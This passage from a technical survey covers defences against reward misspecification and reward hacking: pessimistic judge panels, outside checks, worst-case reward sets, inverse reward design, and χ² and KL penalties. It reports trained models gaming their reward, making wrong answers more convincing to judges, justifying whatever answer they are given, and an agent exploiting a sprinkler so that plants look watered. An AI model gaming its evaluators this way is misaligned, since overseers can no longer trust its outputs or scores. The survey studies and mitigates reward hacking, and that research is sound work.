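The last two quantities refer to responses from the starting policy, and C depends on the KL penalty λ and the range of the rewards. The proof then sets r to the mean of n independently drawn rewards and s to their expected value, r̄, so the difference between r and s shrinks as n grows. Neither step requires r̄ to equal r*.

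Optimizing against a biased panel can therefore make a policy worse than it was at the start. Suppose a model gives a correct answer half the time and a convincing wrong answer the other half. The correct answer has a true reward of 1 and the wrong answer 0, but the judges give them average scores of 1 and 1.5. With λ = 0.5, optimizing the true reward would raise the share of correct answers to 88%, while optimizing the mean score of an unlimited number of judges would lower it to 27%. Adding judges to a finite panel would make the result more predictable but would not correct the bias.

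The theorem assumes that judges are drawn independently from one population, and a handful of well-known models only roughly fits that assumption. Convergence may also be slow when the KL penalty is weak. If all rewards lie between −1 and 1, the worst-case value of C is e^(2/λ)/λ, which is about 7 when λ is 1 and about 5 billion when λ is 0.1.

### Requiring a unanimous verdict

When judges only accept or reject, taking the minimum means accepting a response only if every judge does. Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, tested this rule on GSM8K. Zhou trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on its own verdicts about its answers, without showing it the correct answers, and kept it from writing out its reasoning, which held its accuracy to about 20%. During training, the share of its own answers that the model accepted rose from 72% to 94%, but its accuracy did not improve.

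Zhou then gave the answers to judges that were not used in training. The table shows how many of the wrong answers each judge accepted.

| Judge | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| The model itself | 65% | 91% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 48% | 57% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 76% | 92% |
| All three unanimously | 44% | 55% |

Requiring unanimity helped, but the panel still accepted more than half of the wrong answers (65% on average in three repetitions of the experiment). Correlation between the verdicts explains only part of this, since independent judges with the same acceptance rates would have unanimously accepted 47%. The larger problem is that training against one judge made wrong answers more convincing to all three, and training directly against the unanimous panel did not solve this.

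The damage depended on how often the model was wrong. When Zhou let it reason step by step, it started with 84% accuracy on a related set of problems. After training, the share of accepted answers exceeded its accuracy by only about 9 percentage points.

Disagreement between judges can still help with errors they don't share. In *Judging the Judges*, Liu, Harrington and colleagues (2026) trained a model to answer medical questions using scores from Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and DeepSeek-V3.1. On HealthBench, a test of medical answers, the model scored 0.338 when trained on DeepSeek's scores alone and 0.307 when trained on the average of both judges' scores. Ignoring the roughly 5% of responses on which the judges disagreed most raised the 0.307 to 0.347. Another language model, GPT-4o-mini, graded the test, so part of this gain could come from errors it shares with the two judges.

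### What an outside check adds

An exact check of a response's quality provides information that the scores lack. In the example with responses A and B, verifying that A's quality is 5 would rule out the first account and show that the judges overrated A by 3 points on average. Repeating the check on many responses would show which kinds of responses the panel tends to overrate.

Rentschler and Roberts returned to using the model as its own judge, but included the correct answer in the judge's prompt for some of the training problems. Accuracy stayed stable throughout the extended training when they did this for 10% of the problems, and declined only slightly when they did it for 1%.

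Such rare checks can work because a wrong answer that fails one loses so much reward. Suppose a judge gives "Yes" a probability of 0.95 for a convincing wrong answer and 0.90 for a plain correct one, but only 0.01 for the wrong answer when the judge has the correct answer to compare it with. Under the logarithmic reward, the wrong answer earns 0.054 more than the correct one on each unchecked problem and 4.5 less on each checked one, so its expected reward is lower once more than about 1.2% of problems are checked. If the reward were the probability itself, the threshold would be about 5.3%. This reasoning assumes that the model cannot distinguish checked problems from unchecked ones and makes the same kinds of mistakes on both.

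Zhou's experiments also suggest that the reward caused the failure. When Zhou rewarded correct final answers instead of the judge's approval, accuracy rose by about 3 percentage points and the gap between approval and accuracy hardly changed. The share of wrong answers accepted fell from 72% to 1.2% when the judge had to commit to its own answer before using the model's. This method needs no answer key, but the judge must be able to solve the problems. Kim and colleagues found that judges that compare answers with their own tend to overrate less accurate models, because they mark an answer as correct when they have made the same mistake.

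Other methods use other kinds of information. *CARE* (2026) assumes that hidden factors such as verbosity or formality cause the judges' shared errors, and uses that assumption to estimate those factors from the scores. *VoirDire* (2026) describes making controlled changes that should not affect a response's score, measuring how the judges' scores shift, and giving less weight to shifts of that kind. *JURY-RL* (2026) uses an exact check during training. It finds the most common answer among a model's sampled responses, and the responses that gave that answer earn a positive reward only if the proof checker Lean verifies it.

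Exact checks are hard to find outside fields like mathematics and programming. When Afrin and Shihab compared two reward models as stand-ins for true quality, the models' scores had a rank correlation of 0.42 on GSM8K but −0.21 on open-ended prompts. Even with correct answers available, the audit would have needed about 100,000 pairs of responses, rather than the 80 it had, to estimate the panel's error precisely enough for a useful guarantee.

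An exact check can also measure the wrong thing. In another experiment, Rentschler and Roberts included the correct answer in the model's prompt during training, then replaced it with a random answer at test time. A model rewarded for exact matches had learned to justify whatever answer it was given. A model trained with a judge that checked whether the solution followed logically from the question solved more than 80% of the test problems despite the misleading answers.

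## Worst-case optimization over a set of possible rewards

An ensemble or panel contains a handful of models, so pessimism can use only the alternatives that those models happen to express. Designers can instead define a set of all the rewards they consider possible, and look for the policy π̂ that does best under the worst reward in the set. If the true reward is in the set, then for any other policy π,

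true value of π̂ ≥ worst-case value of π̂ ≥ worst-case value of π

The first inequality holds because the true reward is in the set, and the second because π̂ has the highest worst-case value. This argument works whether the uncertainty comes from too little data or from a badly chosen reward, but it fails if the true reward is missing from the set. The methods below differ mainly in how they choose the set.

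### Rewards that fit the preference data

*Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons* (Zhu, Jordan and Jiao, 2023) builds the set of possible rewards from people's comparisons of responses. It assumes the labels follow the Bradley-Terry model and that the reward for response a to prompt s is θ · φ(s,a), a weighted sum of known features φ with unknown weights θ. In a language model, the features usually come from the pretrained network without its last layer.

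Their method finds the weights that make the labels most likely, then forms a set Θ of all weights close enough to these to be plausible given the data. The policy maximizes

min over θ in Θ of E[θ · (φ(s,π(s)) − v)]

Here v holds the features of a typical response, which serves as a reference point because comparisons reveal only differences in reward. If the data cover all the relevant features, then with probability at least 1 − δ,

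true value of the best policy − true value of the learned policy ≤ C × √((d + log(1/δ))/n) × (coverage term)

where d is the number of features, n is the number of comparisons, and C depends on how large the features and weights can be. The coverage term is large if the best policy's responses differ from the typical response in ways that the compared responses rarely differed from each other.

Pessimism is necessary for this result. Zhu and colleagues construct a four-action problem in which a policy that maximizes reward under the most likely weights loses at least 0.1 on average, however large the number of comparisons n, while the pessimistic policy's loss shrinks in proportion to 1/√n.

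Gupta, Fisch and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Preference Hacking in Policy Optimization with Pessimism*, drop the Bradley-Terry assumption. Their set contains preference functions p, where p(y,y′) is the probability that a person prefers response y to response y′. A function belongs to the set if it fits the labels almost as well as the best-fitting one. Leaving out the KL penalties, the policy maximizes

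min over π′ and p of p(π,π′)

which is its lowest probability of being preferred to a rival policy π′.

The rivals must stay close to the responses in the data. Suppose the data show that people always prefer y₁ to y₂, but contain no comparisons with a third response, y₃. If the rival could give y₃, a policy that always gives y₁ would lose every time in the worst case. The safest policy would then give y₃ half the time, even though nobody has evaluated it. Restricting the rival to y₁ and y₂ makes y₁ the best choice.

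With this restriction, people prefer the learned policy to any covered policy with probability at least 1/2 − 2√(Cε). C limits how far the covered policies can differ from the data, and ε bounds the average disagreement between functions in the set on pairs of responses like those in the data. If C is 4 and ε is 0.0001, no covered policy can win more than 54% of comparisons against the learned one.

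Both guarantees therefore require a model class that can express the true preferences and data that cover a good policy. The data must cover a good policy because both guarantees are weak relative to a policy whose responses nobody compared.

Gupta and colleagues' algorithm, P3O, approximates the worst case by training the preference model against the policy. Each update lowers the probability that the model assigns to the policy winning, while a penalty keeps the model's predictions on the original data nearly unchanged. In their helpfulness tests, ordinary reinforcement learning produced lists in nearly all replies, while P3O produced them at a rate closer to that in the data. In their summarization tests, P3O's summaries settled at about the length of the summaries people had preferred, and Gemini 1.5 Flash preferred them to those from ordinary reinforcement learning 63% of the time.

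Ensembles failed to prevent these same habits in the experiments of Eisenstein and colleagues, probably because all the members extrapolated the same way. Training the preference model against the policy produces a model that fits the data but gives low scores to what the policy currently writes. Such a model can penalize very long summaries even if no independently trained model would.

### When the raters are wrong

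Both papers use "true" for the preferences that generated the labels. If the raters misjudge responses in a consistent way, the guarantees apply to their mistaken preferences.

More data can then remove the correct reward from the set. In the earlier example of shared labeling conditions, people should be evenly divided between two responses, but the raters choose one of them 53% of the time. After 100 comparisons, a typical 95% confidence interval runs from 43% to 63%, which still includes 50%. After 10,000, it runs from 52% to 54%, so a method that considers only rewards whose predicted preference rate falls within the interval excludes the correct one.

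Some consistent errors are harmless. *Pointwise or Pairwise* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026) studies numerical ratings in which part of the rating depends only on the prompt and the model class may be unable to express that part. If the model learns to predict the ratings themselves, the bound on its error contains a misspecification term that more data do not remove. The term disappears if the model instead learns the differences between ratings of responses to the same prompt. A rater who is too strict about every answer to a hard question then does no lasting harm, but a rater who favors long answers still does, because that error changes the differences.

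The evaluation in the P3O experiments also had a bias of this kind. When Gemini judged helpfulness, it chose the replies of a method without pessimism over P3O's 67% of the time, although the other method's replies were much longer and more than half of them contained lists. P3O did much better against this method when Gupta and colleagues asked for replies that were both helpful and concise. Its advantage depended on the evaluation criteria, and the training data could not determine which criteria were right.

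### Including a reward without the mistake

In the earlier example with three actions, the specified reward mistakenly adds 8 to B. Suppose the designers suspect this and include a second reward without the bonus.

| Action | With the bonus | Without the bonus | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| B | 14 | 6 | 6 |
| C | 5 | 5 | 5 |

Action A has the best worst case, so the agent chooses it, as the designers want. An ensemble of critics trained on the faulty reward never contains the alternative reward function without the bonus, because that alternative comes from the designers' suspicion that the bonus is a mistake.

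### Inverse reward design

Designers often cannot say which part of a reward is wrong, but they may know where they tested it. Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse Reward Design*, use this knowledge to build the set. They treat the specified reward as evidence about the true one and assume that

P(specified reward | true reward) ∝ e^(β × U)

where U is the true value, in the training environment, of the behavior that the specified reward produces, and β reflects how competent the designer is. Combining this with a prior over possible true rewards gives a posterior distribution. The agent draws a sample of rewards from this distribution and plans for the worst of them.

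The main example is a robot that has to reach a target on a map. The designer prefers dirt to grass and tests the reward on a map with only dirt and grass. The robot then encounters lava. Any reward for lava would have produced the same behavior on the test map, so the posterior includes rewards that heavily penalize lava, and the robot goes around it.

The method reduced the number of runs that touched lava, including when the robot had no lava detector and received only 50 sensor readings for each cell. It did less well when the designer defined the reward through a classifier trained on the other ground types. The method then had to find a weighted sum of the sensor readings that explained behavior based on the classifier's labels, which was harder because the labels are a nonlinear function of the readings.

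Inverse reward design protects against situations the designer did not consider, but it can make an agent more confident in a mistake that was already present during testing. Suppose the true reward is initially equally likely to have the bonus on B or not. If B was unavailable during testing, the specified reward leads the agent to A under both hypotheses, and each keeps a probability of 50%.

Now suppose B was available, so the specified reward led the agent to choose it. For simplicity, assume the designer could only have written a reward that leads to A or one that leads to B. With β = 1, a designer who wanted the bonus would write the reward that leads to B with probability e¹⁴/(e¹⁴ + e¹⁰), or 98.2%. A designer who did not want the bonus would write it with probability e⁶/(e⁶ + e¹⁰), or 1.8%. The correct reward's probability therefore falls from 50% to 1.8%, and a sample of 20 rewards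 would miss it about 70% of the time.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that their model of designers' errors is simple and leave systematic errors to future work. They also note that the method cannot be expected to work unless the prior gives some weight to the true reward or a good approximation of it.

### Rewards at a limited angle from the proxy

Karwowski and colleagues define the set of possible rewards geometrically, which requires no theory of how designers make mistakes. In a small environment, a reward function is a list of numbers, one for each action in each state. A policy can be described by a second list, its occupancy measure, which gives the discounted number of times the policy takes each action in each state. Multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the results gives the policy's value.

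Each list is a vector, so two rewards have an angle between them. After removing any part of the rewards that cannot affect how they rank policies, an angle of zero means that they rank all policies the same way. The set contains every reward of a given size within an angle θ of the proxy. The policy with the best worst case then maximizes

(occupancy along the proxy) − tan θ × (occupancy perpendicular to the proxy)

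The perpendicular part has no effect on the proxy's value, but it could lower the true value.

In the example with actions A, B and C, the angle between the specified and true rewards is about 75°. This is calculated after subtracting each reward's average over the three actions, because adding a constant to every action's reward doesn't change how policies rank. If θ is just large enough for the set to include the true reward, the policy with the best worst case chooses A 36% of the time and B 64%. Its true value is 7.43, compared with 6 for always choosing B and 10 for always choosing A. It doesn't always choose A because the set also contains many rewards under which A is bad.

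Karwowski and colleagues also derive a rule that stops ordinary training early, once the proxy value gained per unit of change in the occupancy measure falls below sin θ times the size of the proxy. At θ = 30°, training stops when the gain is less than half of what it would be if the policy could move directly toward the proxy. In their small generated environments, the rule prevented the decline in true reward in every case. But if θ is smaller than the real angle between the proxy and the true reward, the result can be as bad as training without the rule.

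### Proxies that work for ordinary behavior

A large angle can make a proxy look worse than it is, since the proxy may be inaccurate only in situations that rarely arise. Laidlaw and colleagues therefore measure the correlation between the proxy and the true reward over the states and actions visited by a base policy, which represents ordinary behavior. A proxy is ρ-correlated if this correlation is ρ > 0 (they write r instead of ρ). Reward hacking occurs when a policy optimized for such a proxy earns less true reward than the base policy.

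The definition leads to a lower bound on true reward. Rescale both rewards so that each has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 under the base policy. Then

true reward = ρ × proxy + √(1−ρ²) × u

where u is some unknown reward that is uncorrelated with the proxy. Suppose a new policy raises the average proxy reward by x. How much u can fall depends on how much the new policy's visits differ from the base policy's, as measured by the χ² divergence. For each visit by the new policy, take the ratio of its frequency to the base policy's frequency. The average of these ratios, minus 1, is χ². The largest possible fall in u is √(χ² − x²), so

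gain in true reward ≥ ρx − √(1−ρ²) × √(χ² − x²)

Liu and colleagues derive this exact worst case and train policies to maximize it. The earlier bound of Laidlaw and colleagues is slightly looser:

gain in true reward ≥ (x − √((1−ρ²) × χ²))/ρ

For a policy with x = 0.8 and χ² = 1, the exact bound guarantees a gain of 0.28 standard deviations if ρ is 0.8. If ρ is 0.5, the same policy could lose 0.12. Both bounds also require that the new policy only does things the base policy sometimes does, because the correlation places no limit on the true reward elsewhere.

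Laidlaw and colleagues turned their bound into a training objective, the proxy reward minus a multiple of √χ². They compared it with the usual KL penalty, which measures only how the policy's action choices change in each state. The figures are median true rewards over five runs, with those for traffic and glucose in thousands. In the gridworld, a robot waters tomatoes, but the proxy also rewards it for standing in a sprinkler that makes every plant look watered.

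| Environment | Base policy | KL penalty on actions | χ² penalty on states and actions visited | Trained on true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | −2.28 | −1.33 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| COVID response | −12.26 | −12.20 | −11.17 | −2.65 |
| Glucose | −72.6 | −73.4 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
| Tomato gridworld | 5.86 | 6.33 | 9.17 | 8.54 |

The χ² penalty prevented reward hacking in all four environments. In the glucose task, where training on the proxy alone had been disastrous, it improved on the base policy by 86% as much as training on the true reward did, but in the COVID task it improved by only 11% as much.

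The KL penalty on actions did not help the glucose patient because small changes in each dose add up. A policy that gives slightly less insulin every time looks much like the base policy in any one state, but it eventually takes the patient's glucose far outside the healthy range. The χ² penalty measures how often the policy reaches such states. It also grows faster than the KL divergence for behavior that is rare under the base policy. If a policy visits a state 100 times as often as the base policy does, that visit contributes a ratio of 100 to the average in χ², but only log 100, or 4.6, to the average in the KL divergence.

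For a language model that gives a single response, penalizing actions and penalizing visits are equivalent. With a larger reward model as the true reward, the base policy scored 16.37. Training on the proxy alone lowered the score to 9.16, while training with a KL penalty raised it to 16.81 and training with a χ² penalty raised it to 16.94.

These results are somewhat optimistic because the table shows each method at the penalty strength that gave the highest true reward. Liu and colleagues note that designers could not choose the strength this way in practice. They instead pick the value of ρ with the best worst-case return, but say there is not yet a principled way to choose ρ. In their language-model experiment, they also tested an ensemble of reward models, which improved the true reward only slightly over the base policy and had a lower worst-case return than their own method.

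The base policy supplies much of the information about what the designers want. If it chooses all three actions equally often in the A, B, C example, the correlation is 0.25, the cosine of the 75° angle, and the exact worst-case method again chooses A 36% of the time and B 64%. If the base policy instead chooses B only 1% of the time and splits the rest equally between A and C, the correlation rises to 0.95. The method then chooses A 96.5% of the time and B 3.5%, which gives a true value of 9.86. As with the offline agents trained on false rewards, staying near known behavior helps most when people have already avoided the action whose reward is too high.

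### How a KL penalty protects against a changed reward

Using a KL penalty is mathematically equivalent to worst-case optimization, though many developers who use one don't think of it that way. *Your Policy Regularizer is Secretly an Adversary* (2022) derives the reward changes that a policy trained with a KL penalty, or one of several related penalties, is robust to.

For a single decision, let π₀ be the starting policy and λ the strength of the penalty. Imagine an opponent who subtracts an amount Δ(a) from the reward of each action a, where Δ can be negative. The penalized value of a policy π is its value against the worst such change:

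E_π[r] − λ × KL(π‖π₀) = min over Δ of E_π[r − Δ]

The opponent may use any Δ for which the average of e^(Δ/λ) under π₀ is at most 1. Lowering the reward of an action that is common under π₀ uses up more of this limit than lowering the reward of a rare action by the same amount. The choice that lowers π's expected reward the most is Δ = λ × log(π/π₀), which penalizes each action in proportion to the log of how many times more likely training has made it.

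The real error in a reward need not obey the opponent's rule, but subtracting a constant from it always produces a Δ that does. If m(a) is the amount by which the specified reward overrates action a, this gives

true value of π ≥ E_π[r] − λ × KL(π‖π₀) − λ × log(average of e^(m/λ) under π₀)

The last term is the loss caused by the misspecification. It is small when the starting policy rarely takes the overrated actions. The table applies the formula to the A, B, C example with λ = 2.

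| | B chosen 1% of the time at first | All actions equally likely at first |
|---|---|---|
| True value of the starting policy | 7.49 | 7.00 |
| Price of the misspecification | 0.86 | 5.87 |
| Guaranteed true value after training | 8.15 | 6.20 |
| Actual true value after training | 9.18 | 6.46 |
| Share of choices that go to B after training | 12% | 87% |

In the first case, the penalty guarantees an improvement even though the reward is wrong. In the second, the guarantee still holds but is too weak to be useful, and training makes the policy worse. Describing a KL-regularized policy as "robust" is therefore not very informative unless we also know which actions the reward overrates and how often the starting policy takes them.

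*Regularized Policies are Reward Robust* (2021) tested a related regularizer, which rewards an agent for keeping its actions random. It trained SAC on deliberately altered rewards and measured performance on the original ones. In the HalfCheetah task, some randomness improved results, but the strongest setting made them worse.

### The cost of a wide set

Adding rewards to a set makes it more likely to include the true one, but can rule out good behavior. Suppose the designers add a third candidate to the A, B, C example, under which A and B are each worth 4 and C is still worth 5. The worst cases are now 4 for A, 4 for B and 5 for C, so the agent chooses C. The true reward is in the set and the guarantee holds, since C's true value is no lower than its worst case. But C is the worst of the three actions under the true reward, and the agent gives up half the value it could have had.

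The experiments show similar losses. Karwowski and colleagues' early-stopping rule gave up between 10% and 44% of the reward on average, depending on the type and size of the environment. They recommend such methods mainly where avoiding a decline in true reward is essential. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' robot avoids lava because it is unfamiliar, and it would avoid an unfamiliar pot of gold for the same reason.

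Designers can narrow the set if they know something about the true reward's structure. Liu and colleagues restricted the set to weighted sums of known features, such as speed and acceleration in the traffic task. This improved worst-case performance among rewards built from those features, but the advantage shrank when the true reward depended on features the designers had left out, such as commute time.

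They can also ask people about the cases where the candidate rewards disagree, as Hadfield-Menell and colleagues suggest. With only the first two candidates in the A, B, C example, the cautious choice is A, which earns the agent 4 less than B if the bonus on B is intended. One reliable answer about whether the bonus is intended would let the agent choose correctly between A and B.
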